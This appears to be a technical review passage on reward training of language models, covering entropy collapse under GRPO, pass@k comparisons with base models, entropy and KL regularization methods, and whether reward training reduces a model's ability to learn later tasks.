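Cui and colleagues fitted the curve $R = -ae^{H} + b$, where $R$ is the model's score and $H$ is its entropy, to the first 36 training steps of several Qwen2.5 models. It predicted scores over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. The constants $a$ and $b$ depended on the model and the training data but not on which of three algorithms they used. With invented values of $a = 10$ and $b = 50$, a model would score about 28% at an entropy of 0.8 and 38% at 0.2, and would reach its ceiling of $b - a = 40\%$ at zero entropy.

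They concluded that the models gain reward by losing entropy, and that performance stops improving when no entropy is left. The fit is impressive as a forecast but weaker as evidence of a cause, because any two quantities that change quickly at first and then level off together will lie close to some smooth curve.

### How the learning signal disappears

There is a more direct way for reward training to stall. Cui and colleagues' main algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer $i$ is

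$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing. With 8 answers per prompt, a reward of 1 or 0 and a success rate of $p$, the expected variance of the rewards within a group is

$$p(1-p) \times \tfrac{7}{8}$$

If a policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the expected variance of the 0/1 rewards in a group of eight answers is $\frac{7}{8}p(1-p)$. This is 0.219 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.009 at $p = 0.99$. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the updates from a mixed group, which has both correct and wrong answers, don't shrink. In a group with seven correct answers, the single wrong one has an advantage of −2.6. However, mixed groups become rarer as $p$ approaches 1. The probability that a group is mixed is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$, which is 99% at $p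 = 0.5$ and 8% at $p = 0.99$.

A scarce signal matters little when a model already solves a problem 99% of the time. But the formula is symmetric, so the signal is just as scarce at 1%, where the model still has nearly everything to learn. If the model gives the right answer once in 10,000 samples, only about one group of eight in 1,250 contains it. Entropy collapse pushes the success rate on each prompt towards 0% or 100%, since a model that gives nearly the same answer every time is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. High entropy doesn't guarantee a signal either, because eight different wrong answers all earn zero.

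### When a fall in entropy does no harm

Any model that learns to avoid mistakes becomes more certain, so some loss of entropy is simply a sign of learning. Yu and colleagues separate the harmless part with an exact identity. Let $Y$ be the whole answer, $R$ whether it is correct, and $p$ the probability that it is:

$$H(Y) = H(R) + p\,H(Y \mid \text{correct}) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid \text{wrong})$$

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, choosing among four equally likely correct answers and 16 equally likely wrong ones. Its entropy is 2.77 nats. Training could remove all the wrong answers and keep the four correct ones equally likely, or it could leave the success rate at one half, with one correct answer and four equally likely wrong ones. Entropy falls to 1.39 nats in both cases, but in the first the model now always solves the problem, while in the second it has lost three correct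 answers without becoming more accurate.

Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using each of six algorithms. The algorithms' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the larger model still improved from 36.0% to 71.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 71.8% under GRPO. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences between algorithms mean little, but the model trained with GTPO had clearly learned a great deal despite having almost no token entropy.

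Performance can also rise without a loss of entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an entropy bonus that grew whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Entropy dipped, recovered and then fluctuated around that value. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, kept rising and overtook that of an ordinary run, which had leveled off early. This result doesn't contradict the fitted curve, which described runs without such an intervention. Cui and colleagues themselves doubt that the curve is universal, because other groups saw different patterns with other models and data.

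Jin and colleagues also found that the relationship varied by task. In models trained only on mathematics, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89 on a coding benchmark and +0.63 on an instruction-following one. Training can also go wrong while entropy rises. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) describes unstable runs of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Entropy collapsed in some of these runs and rose markedly in others.

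*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that "policy convergence and entropy collapse are not the same event", and it calls a fall in entropy a collapse only if the fall is sustained and the reward has stopped rising at the same time. This is a sensible working rule, although a model that has learned everything its training problems can teach would also meet both conditions.

### Many wordings, few strategies

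Token entropy also fails to separate variety in method from variety in wording. A model that solves every geometry problem with coordinates could still have high token entropy if it phrased each solution differently.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, constructed a case in which the entropy of the choice among strategies fell from 2.77 to 2.14 nats while token entropy rose from 6.85 to 7.27. A developer who tracked only token entropy would have missed the narrowing. The two entropies can diverge because a policy that concentrates on fewer strategies may spread its probability more widely within each of them.

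Liu's model of reward training has a fixed set of strategies that the language model shares across all prompts. Strategy $j$ has an average success rate $f_j$ and a starting probability $w_{0,j}$. After training for a time $\tau$, its probability is

$$w_{\tau,j} \propto w_{0,j}\, e^{\tau f_j}$$

Liu calls this an exponential tilt. It holds exactly for an idealized version of the natural policy gradient, and GRPO stayed close to it in Liu's simulations. As $\tau$ grows, probability moves towards the strategies with the highest success rates.

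The tilt explains where Cui and colleagues' curve might come from. Let $b$ be the success rate of the best strategy, and suppose that the number of strategies within a gap $g$ of the best grows like $g^\kappa$. During training, the average shortfall $b - R$ shrinks like $\kappa/\tau$, and the number of strategies still in use shrinks like $\tau^{-\kappa}$. Since entropy is the logarithm of that number, eliminating $\tau$ gives

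$$b - R = a\exp(H/\kappa)$$

With $\kappa = 1$, this is the curve Cui and colleagues fitted. Other values describe models with more or fewer strategies nearly as good as the best, so the curve's shape may differ between models. The law applies only in the middle of training. In Liu's model, a policy that has put all its probability on the best strategy scores $b$, so the predicted ceiling of $b - a$ comes from extending the curve beyond the range where this theory supports it.

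In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) make the stronger claim that training removes a model's strategies until too few remain to sustain its accuracy, which then collapses. They define a strategy as a group of answers that training updates tend to strengthen or weaken together. In their experiments, models from two families first improved and then suddenly lost most of their accuracy under GRPO and four related training methods. They explain this with two theorems. Under the first, GRPO and two of its variants will very probably put nearly all the probability for a prompt on a single strategy, as long as accuracy stays above zero and below 100%. Under the second, a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to keep a given accuracy.

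The argument depends on several assumptions, including specific relations between the learning rate and the length of the answers. The second theorem also needs problems with many different possible answers, so it doesn't apply to GPQA, a science test with four choices per question. Huang and colleagues report that concentration need not cause a collapse there. The minimum number of strategies depends on an unspecified constant, so a developer can't calculate it from the theorem.

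Yu and colleagues' measurements are hard to reconcile with near-total concentration. They grouped correct solutions by method and calculated the effective number of methods, which is the exponential of the entropy over the groups. After one pass through 8,000 problems, this number had fallen in every trained model they could assess, but only to between 84% and almost 100% of its starting value. The two studies define strategies differently, and longer training might narrow the models further. For now, there is fairly good evidence that reward training reduces the variety of methods, but not that it usually leaves only one.

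### The dispute over pass@k

If training removes strategies, a trained model should have a lower pass@k than its base model when $k$, the number of attempts at each problem, is large. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily declined.

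Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. The problems that a trained model solved were nearly a subset of those its base model solved, and the base model gave the trained model's answers high probability. Some of the base model's correct answers could have been lucky guesses, since a wrong argument can end in the right number, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also held for code, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance.

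Low token entropy explains only part of the gap in pass@k between the trained model and the base model. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens its token probabilities, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. This makes sense if training shifted probability between strategies, because flattening the token probabilities varies the wording but doesn't necessarily bring back a neglected strategy.

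Liu's model shows how the pass@k curves can cross. Suppose strategy A always solves 80% of the problems and strategy B always solves the other 20%, but neither solves any of the other's problems. A base model that picks each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50%, and with 16 attempts it solves almost every problem. If training raises the probability of A to 99%, pass@1 rises to 79%, but pass@16 falls to 83% because the model rarely tries B. Further training on B's problems would also be slow, since only 8% of groups of eight attempts would contain a correct answer.

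Liu proved that if each strategy is the only one that solves some of the problems, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. That alone doesn't make the pass@k curves cross, but they must cross if, in addition, only strategies with below-average success rates can solve the hardest problems. If a successful strategy also works on those problems, the trained model can stay ahead at every $k$. Published results for a 7-billion-parameter model fit this. On one benchmark, GRPO's lead over the base model shrank from 14.9 points at $k = 1$ to 3.0 at $k = 64$, and the base model led by 0.8 at $k = 256$. On MATH500, the curves did not cross within 256 attempts.

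However, Liu's conclusion that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" goes further than the model supports. The model fixes the set of strategies and each strategy's success rate on each problem, so training within it can't add a strategy or improve an existing one. The theorem therefore can't show that real training never does so.

Some evidence suggests that it can. Nguyen and colleagues' model made steady progress on problems it had never solved before. Liu also cites ProRL, a study of much longer training that reported trained models staying ahead of their base models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then continues reinforcement learning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and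 DeepSeek base models. The new problem-solving methods may have come from the teacher, though, and Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions widens the range of problems a model can solve.

The original finding therefore describes many ordinary training runs, but it is not a limit on reinforcement learning. The size of the effect also varies. Of Yu and colleagues' six trained 3-billion-parameter models, four slightly exceeded the base model's pass@64 of 92.8% on MATH500. The model trained with GTPO, which kept the fewest methods, fell to 85.6%.

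### Why a simple entropy bonus does not work well

The traditional way to keep entropy up is to add it to the objective with a small weight. Cui and colleagues found the weight hard to tune. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but the model did no better than with other methods.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trace the problem to the size of the vocabulary and the length of the answers. If a model is certain of the next token, moving 1% of the probability to one sensible alternative raises entropy by 0.06 nats, but spreading the same 1% over 100,000 tokens raises it by 0.17. The entropy bonus therefore rewards nonsense more than real alternatives. One meaningless token also makes the following ones harder to predict, so the disorder grows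 as the answer continues. In their experiment with a bonus weight of 0.005, the model was producing mostly meaningless text by step 40.

SIREN applies an entropy bonus only to the most probable tokens, and only at positions where the model is most uncertain. It also pulls entropy towards its starting value instead of continually raising it. Its accuracy averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.5% for the plain entropy bonus and 44.2% for a GRPO variant with no bonus.

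The KL penalty used in RLHF is another traditional remedy, but it holds back learning. In Cui and colleagues' tests, it stabilized entropy but lowered performance. Yue and colleagues found that it left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. Huang and colleagues proved that a penalty of fixed strength can't keep a policy from concentrating on one strategy if that strategy earns enough more reward than the others. With a penalty weight of 0.01, a lead of 0.1 in average reward multiplies the odds in favor of the better strategy by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

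### Changing which tokens training reinforces

A more targeted remedy changes the clipping rule that GRPO takes from PPO. For each sampled token, the algorithm divides the token's new probability by its old one and stops reinforcing a rewarded token once this ratio passes 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches this limit, because its probability would have to rise to 1.08. For a token with a probability of 0.01, reinforcement stops at about 0.012. The rule therefore mainly restrains rare tokens that led to correct answers, which are the ones that raise entropy when reinforced.

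Raising the limit to 1.28, a change known as clip-higher, lets the probability of rare tokens rise faster. After ten batches at the limit, a token that started at 0.01 could reach about 0.12 instead of 0.06. Jin and colleagues found that clip-higher prevented the collapse and even increased entropy during training, and *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports the same contrast with the standard limit. Loosening the lower limit reduces entropy, because training can then make unlikely tokens even less likely.

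Cui and colleagues instead restrict the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. At the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Clip-Cov picks a random sample of high-covariance tokens, 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-covariance tokens in the update but penalizes changes to their probabilities. They compared these methods on seven mathematics benchmarks:

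| Method | Average accuracy, 7B model | Average accuracy, 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

When entropy had leveled off under plain GRPO, it was still more than ten times higher under KL-Cov. KL-Cov improved scores most for the larger model on the hardest tests, raising its 2024 AIME score from 21.8% to 36.8%. Clip-higher helped early on but later became unstable.

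Other researchers found smaller benefits. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, Clip-Cov averaged 43.0% and KL-Cov 44.5%, both close to the 44.2% of their baseline, a GRPO variant. Yu and colleagues got their best average from Clip-Cov with the 3-billion-parameter model and from KL-Cov with the larger one. But when they trained the larger model with Clip-Cov, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its answers grew until they hit the length limit. Nearly every answer then failed, so most groups of sampled answers had no variation in reward, and the model had almost no signal to help it recover. This was a single run, but it shows that protecting entropy doesn't guarantee a learning signal.

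### Going back, or keeping several strategies alive

Tai and colleagues let the collapse happen and then undo it. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to research questions on the web, using up to 75 rounds of searches and other tool calls. An early choice about what to search for can determine everything that follows, so even a modest loss of entropy may close off many lines of research. Their system compares moving averages of entropy and answer quality. If entropy has dropped sharply while quality has stayed flat for several checks in a row, the system restores the weights and optimizer from before the collapse, then resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a learning rate reduced from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

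After the rollback, entropy recovered and the agent scored higher on validation questions than the original run had at the same stage, so the original plateau was not the limit of what the agent could learn. However, the researchers report only one such recovery, and they changed the bonus and the learning rate together, so it is unclear which change helped. The rollback also requires a checkpoint from before the collapse, so the result doesn't show that a collapsed policy could recover without returning to an earlier state.

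Huang and colleagues try to preserve strategies directly. Before training, another language model writes four short suggestions for each problem, each naming a different method. The model in training samples answers under all four, and an extra term in the objective slows methods whose correct solutions are gaining probability faster than the rest. The term compares only relative growth, so all four methods can improve together. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 43.3% for the best alternative. The suggestions alone brought little or no benefit, which indicates that the extra term was essential.

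The advantage persisted with more attempts, and at $k = 128$ the same model was 32.6 points ahead of the baselines on that test. The test has only 30 questions, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap amounts to about ten more problems solved. The method requires someone who knows in advance which alternatives are worth keeping, or another model that can list them. This requirement is easier to meet for a mathematics problem with four textbook solutions than for behavior nobody has yet thought to ask for.

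## Whether language models trained for reward are harder to train again

Entropy collapse happens within a single training run, and it doesn't show whether the model could still learn something else afterwards. The direct test is to train a model for reward on one task and then another, and compare it with a copy trained only on the second. Few groups have run anything close to this on large pretrained models. One model failed completely at its second task, but most of the reward-trained models in these studies kept learning.

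### One task after another

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, ran the test in two phases on 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. They first trained a model by reinforcement learning on either mathematics or multiple-choice physics. They then started a new reinforcement learning run on HoVer-hard, where the model reads a claim and writes a search query to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check it. For comparison, they also ran the second phase on a model that had skipped the first.

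After training on mathematics, the model's accuracy on HoVer-hard fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there for the remaining 360. After training on physics, the model learned the task, reaching 19.9% by step 400. The original model scores 2.6% before any training on this task, and it peaked at 19.7% in a separate 300-step run. Physics training therefore seems to have done little or no harm, but after mathematics training the model could not learn the new task with this method.

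The failure after mathematics could come from the network or from its training data. Each training step used 32 problems with eight attempts at each. If every problem had a 2.6% success rate and the reward were all or nothing, about six of the 32 groups would contain a success. At a success rate of 0.01%, only about one group every 39 steps would. A model rewarded for boxed numerical answers may stop writing search queries in the required format, which would leave it almost nothing to learn from. The accuracy curve can't distinguish the two explanations, but SFT on example queries could, because it doesn't depend on the model's own successes.

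The mathematics experiment also used an unusual starting model. The standard Qwen3 model already had little room to improve at mathematics, so the researchers made their own starting model with SFT, and it followed instructions less well. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that too much SFT can itself limit what later reinforcement learning achieves.

### Putting part of the learning in the prompt

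Tiwari and colleagues' remedy is to divide the learning between "slow" and "fast" weights. The slow weights are the model's ordinary parameters, which reinforcement learning adjusts. The fast weights are written prompts that accompany each problem. Every six training steps, another language model reads some of the failed attempts and suggests edits to the prompts, and a search procedure called GEPA keeps the prompts that work best on different problems. Reinforcement learning then continues on attempts made with four or eight of these prompts. For a task about predicting the output of Python code, a four-sentence prompt grew into a long list of warnings, such as never to make up numbers. If the prompts hold what is specific to a task, the parameters should need to change less.

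After a model had learned mathematics this way, ordinary reinforcement learning could teach it HoVer-hard about as well as it taught a model that had skipped mathematics. After physics, a model trained this way reached 24.2%, compared with 19.9% for the model trained only by reinforcement learning. The second phase was the same for all the models, so these differences came from the parameters the first phase had produced.

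The researchers also trained one model on three tasks in a row, with 200 steps each on HoVer, code prediction and physics. Plain reinforcement learning worked on HoVer but stalled on code, where accuracy rose only from 18.5% to a peak of 21.1%, while fast-slow training reached 39.8%. Plain reinforcement learning then partly recovered on physics.

This gap overstates the difference between the two sets of parameters, because the fast-slow parameters were scored with their evolved prompt. In a separate run on code alone, fast-slow parameters scored 43.1% with their prompt and 25.1% without it, compared with 38.1% for parameters from plain reinforcement learning. It is also unclear how much the earlier HoVer training contributed to the stall. Reinforcement learning brought the original model to about 40% on code, but in a 500-step run. The code stage of the sequence lasted 200 steps, and there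 is no fresh model trained for the same number of steps to compare it with.

With the order reversed, plain reinforcement learning stalled on code again, at 23.8%. It then reached 49.0% on HoVer, ahead of fast-slow training's 45.6%, which suggests that the network had not lost its plasticity in general. Tiwari and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six small puzzles in turn, such as rotating a matrix or spelling a word backwards, with 100 steps on each. Plain reinforcement learning made progress on all six, but leveled off at 80% on the last one, while fast-slow training reached 99.9%. The particular sequence of tasks seems to have mattered more than the number of tasks.

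### Robots that kept learning

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained such models on sequences of simulated tasks, such as picking up a bowl and placing it on a plate. They used GRPO and did nothing to prevent forgetting. Their main model had 7 billion parameters, but they trained only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small correction:

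$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix and $B$ and $A$ have rank 32, the correction has 256,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million.

One of their comparison methods gave each task its own adapter, so that every task started from the same pretrained model. This is close to a test against a fresh copy. The table gives average success after training on five tasks:

| Set of tasks | Before training | One adapter, tasks in sequence | Separate adapter for each task | All tasks at once |
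|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 56.9% | 81.2% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Object | 55.6% | 93.2% | 92.4% | 95.7% |
| Long-horizon | 83.0% | 89.8% | 88.4% | 90.5% |

The model trained on the tasks in sequence did at least as well as models started fresh, so earlier reward training had not made later tasks harder to learn. Where training on all the tasks at once led by about five points, Hu and colleagues closed the gap by doubling the training on the weakest task. In a run with 30 tasks, the model also retained most of what it had learned.

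The result changed completely when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. Average success on the spatial tasks fell to 7.3%, and forgetting, the average drop on earlier tasks since the model had learned them, rose to 40.9 points. These two figures also reveal how well the model did on each task just after training on it. With $T$ tasks, that average is

$$\text{final success} + \frac{T-1}{T} \times \text{forgetting}$$

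| Training method | Just after each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, adapter | 81% | 81% |
| Reinforcement learning, all weights | 40% | 7% |
| SFT on demonstrations | 93% | 30% |

The model had succeeded 57% of the time before any of this training. Reinforcement learning on all the weights therefore made it worse even at the tasks it was practicing, a decline that goes beyond forgetting earlier tasks. With SFT, the model instead learned each new task well and then lost most of what it had learned. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) also found that when language models were trained by SFT on three tasks in turn, the later tasks were only mildly harder to fit.

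The full-weight result may reflect the learning rate more than the reward. Hu and colleagues used the adapter's rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full training, which is 20 times the rate Tiwari and colleagues used. A rank-512 adapter changed the weights in about as many independent directions on average as full training did, but caused only 0.6 points of forgetting. Full training concentrated its changes much more heavily in some layers.

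Hu and colleagues argue that an adapter is large enough for reinforcement learning because rewards carry so little information. An episode that ends in success or failure provides about one bit, so 50,000 episodes provide far less information than the adapter's 100 million weights can store. They also chose tasks the model could already sometimes solve, which guaranteed a reward signal from the start. HoVer-hard, where starting accuracy was 2.6%, provided a much weaker signal.

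### How far reward training moves a model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its starting point than SFT does for the same gain on the new task. They trained dozens of models with each method, without a KL penalty. Most were 3-billion-parameter language models learning mathematics, science questions or tool use. As the models improved at the new task, reinforcement learning left their scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them considerably.

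An invented example shows why reward training can change a model less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. A model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If reward training only removes the wrong answers, A rises to 80% and B to 20%, and the KL divergence from the original model is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. If every SFT example uses B, the model ends up always giving B, and the divergence is $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, in an idealized setting, policy gradient training converges to the always-correct policy closest to the original. Real reward training often also narrows the choice among correct answers, so it may move the model further from the original.

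How far a model diverged from the original on the new task predicted how much it forgot. A simple curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small digit-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. The small experiment also allowed researchers to choose SFT labels that kept the model as close as possible to the original. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so forgetting depended on how far the model ended up from the original rather than on the training method.

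Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting, not later learning, but there is some reason to expect the two to be linked. A model that stays close to the original still produces most of the original's answers, including those that further training might build on. The fast-slow models are consistent with this, since at equal reward they had drifted up to 70% less than models trained by reinforcement learning alone.

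However, a small divergence can hide the loss of a rare but important behavior. Reducing the chance of a correct answer from 2.6% to 0.01% would nearly eliminate the reward signal, yet it requires a divergence of only about 0.12 nats over the whole answer. Developers also usually measure divergence on the prompts they are training on, but later learning depends on the model's behavior on the next task.

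The divergence also compares only outputs, and two networks with identical outputs can differ in how well they learn. Plasticity injection, for example, can improve an agent's learning without changing its predictions. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) similarly reports that copies of a language model whose rewards depended on their own outputs later learned a new task better than paired copies whose rewards did not. Their answers before the new task did not show this advantage.

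Tiwari and colleagues' results also suggest that distance is not the main explanation. In the mathematics runs, fast-slow training and plain reinforcement learning moved the model equally far at any given accuracy, but only the model trained with plain reinforcement learning failed on HoVer-hard. A KL penalty didn't prevent the stall on code. Accuracy was 20.2% with the penalty and 20.4% without it, though the penalty's weight of 0.001 may have been too small to matter. Mixing in data from earlier tasks gave 19.1%.

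### When the penalty holds the model back

A model can also stop improving because its objective discourages further change. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how RLVR with a fixed reference policy stalls after a few hundred steps. As the model moves away from the reference, the KL penalty grows until it outweighs the reward. Prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model, which resets the penalty to zero.

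The effect is easy to calculate if each round of training reaches its optimum. With reward $r$ and penalty weight $\beta$, the first round takes the original policy $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$. A second round with $\pi_1$ as the reference gives

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} = \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}$$

After $n$ rounds, the policy is the one that a single round with a penalty of $\beta/n$ would have produced. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and one earns 1 more reward than the other. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer are about 7 to 1 after the first round and 55 to 1 after the second.

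*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a fixed penalty, a gradually weakening penalty and resets on a 1-billion-parameter model that was learning to summarize. The weakening penalty beat the fixed one, and resets did slightly better still, perhaps because they keep each round close to a policy that already works.

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA used resets while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model over eight successive runs, which took about 16,000 GPU hours. Performance became unstable and fell towards the end of the first run. The researchers reset the reference model and the optimizer, resumed with the same settings, and scores rose again. They added instruction-following tasks only in the third run, so the model had to learn a new kind of task after two runs of reward training. By the end of training, its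 accuracy had risen by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 54.8 on logic puzzles and 18.1 on instruction following.

This shows that a small model can keep improving through long reward training, but not that it learned as fast as a fresh copy would have. The penalty may not have caused the stalls. Its weight was only 0.0001, which in theory barely restrains the policy, and each reset also cleared the optimizer's running averages.

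A more selective penalty can protect old skills with less cost to new ones. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the ordinary penalty into three parts. If $q$ is the reference's success rate and $p$ the current model's, then

$$D(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi) = D(q \| p) + q\, D(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+} \| \pi^{+}) + (1-q)\, D(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-} \| \pi^{-})$$

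Here $D$ is the KL divergence, and the plus and minus signs mark a policy restricted to its correct and wrong answers, respectively. The first part pulls the success rate back towards its old value, and the last preserves the old mistakes. The new method, correctness-conditioned KL regularization (CoKL), keeps only the middle part, which preserves the mix of correct answers.

The paper proves that the ordinary penalty keeps the best achievable success rate below 100%, whereas CoKL does not. For the form of the penalty used in RLHF, the limit is $\sigma(\text{logit}(q) + 1/\beta)$, where $q$ is the reference's success rate, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, $\text{logit}(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and $\sigma$ is the inverse of logit. If the reference succeeds 20% of the time, the limit is about 40% at $\beta = 1$ but over 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$, so the proof matters mainly for strong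 penalties.

The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat. In the table, 100% for chat means the improvement reached without a penalty. For mathematics, 100% means the score before chat training, and 0% means the score after chat training without a penalty.

| Model size | Chat gain, ordinary penalty | Chat gain, CoKL | Mathematics retained, CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|
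| 0.6 billion | 85% | 101% | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 102% | 101% | 75% |
| 4 billion | 78% | 104% | 46% |

The ordinary penalty reduced how much two of the three models learned in chat training, while CoKL did not. The model used as the 100% mark had also been through mathematics training, so these figures measure how much a penalty interferes with new learning and can't establish whether the earlier reward training had already made chat harder to learn.

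### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different things:

| Study | Model size | Sequence of reward training | What the researchers compared later learning with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues | 8 billion | Two tasks | A model that skipped the first task |
| Tiwari and colleagues | 8 and 4 billion | Three tasks, or six small ones | Fast-slow training |
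| Hu and colleagues | 7 billion (main model) | Five tasks, and one run of 30 | A new adapter for each task |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 1.5 billion | Eight runs on a growing mix of tasks | The model's own earlier scores |
| CoKL | 0.6 to 4 billion | Mathematics, then chat | Training without a penalty |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3 and 7 billion | One task | Nothing, as they measured forgetting |

The robot tasks resembled one another, and the model practiced each for at most 10,240 episodes. Tiwari and colleagues' model made about 51,000 attempts per task in the three-task sequence and had to switch between writing search queries, predicting code and choosing among four answers. The robot study also trained adapters, while Tiwari and colleagues updated the model's own parameters. Any of these differences could explain why one group saw stalls and the other did not. Training the same model on the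 same tasks with and without adapters, each at a suitable learning rate, would show whether adapters matter.

None of these studies shows that a language model's network became unable to fit new data after reward training. Showing that would require a probe task with supplied answers, as in the earlier work on smaller networks, but the later training in these studies relied on reward. The collapse after mathematics is strong evidence that reward training can leave a model that further reward training does not improve. The robot results, the six puzzles and the recovery on HoVer are equally strong evidence that reward training often does not have this effect.

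No one appears to have published a test of this kind at the scale of leading models. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, but only on one task, and Shenfeld and colleagues note that they don't know whether their finding holds for the largest models. Larger networks may be more robust. In pretraining without reward, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that plasticity loss began later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size, and their largest model had only 314 million parameters. Developers put much larger models through several stages of reward training, so a total loss of the ability to learn can't be the usual outcome. A partial loss would be easy to miss, because detecting it requires repeating an expensive stage on a copy of the model that skipped the previous stage.

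## Whether reward is the cause

Most of the failures described so far appeared in agents or models trained for reward, but that doesn't show that reward caused them. Reward training also changes a network's targets as it goes, and it often lasts a long time. Either of these could do the damage by itself. Training without reward can help to separate the three explanations, because they predict different results:

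| Supposed cause | Changing data, no reward | Unchanging data, no reward |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward | No damage | No damage |
| Shifting targets | Damage | No damage |
| Long training | No more damage than with unchanging data | Damage that grows with the length of training |

The explanations are compatible, so more than one could be right.

### Changing data without reward

Some experiments described earlier show that networks can lose plasticity without receiving any reward. Dohare and colleagues' image classifier and Lyle, Zheng and colleagues' digit network both did so on changing tasks.

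The Up n Down experiment comes closer to reinforcement learning, because an agent seeking reward had produced its sequence of prediction problems. But the network that fitted those problems did not choose actions and was not trained to maximize reward. It still became slower at fitting them, so fitting the sequence was enough to slow its learning.

Even a temporary change in the data can do lasting harm. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers for 2,500 passes through a set of small color photographs. They altered the data in one of three ways for the first 1,000 passes, then used the full, correct dataset for the remaining 1,500.

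| Data in the first 1,000 passes | Final error, training images | Final error, new images |
|---|---|---|
| Full and correct | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn each pass and gradually corrected | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small sample, gradually enlarged | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four networks made the same number of updates, so the length of training can't explain the differences. They also fitted the training images almost perfectly, so they had not lost plasticity in the narrower sense. Their problem was closer to the one Ash and Adams found in warm-started networks.

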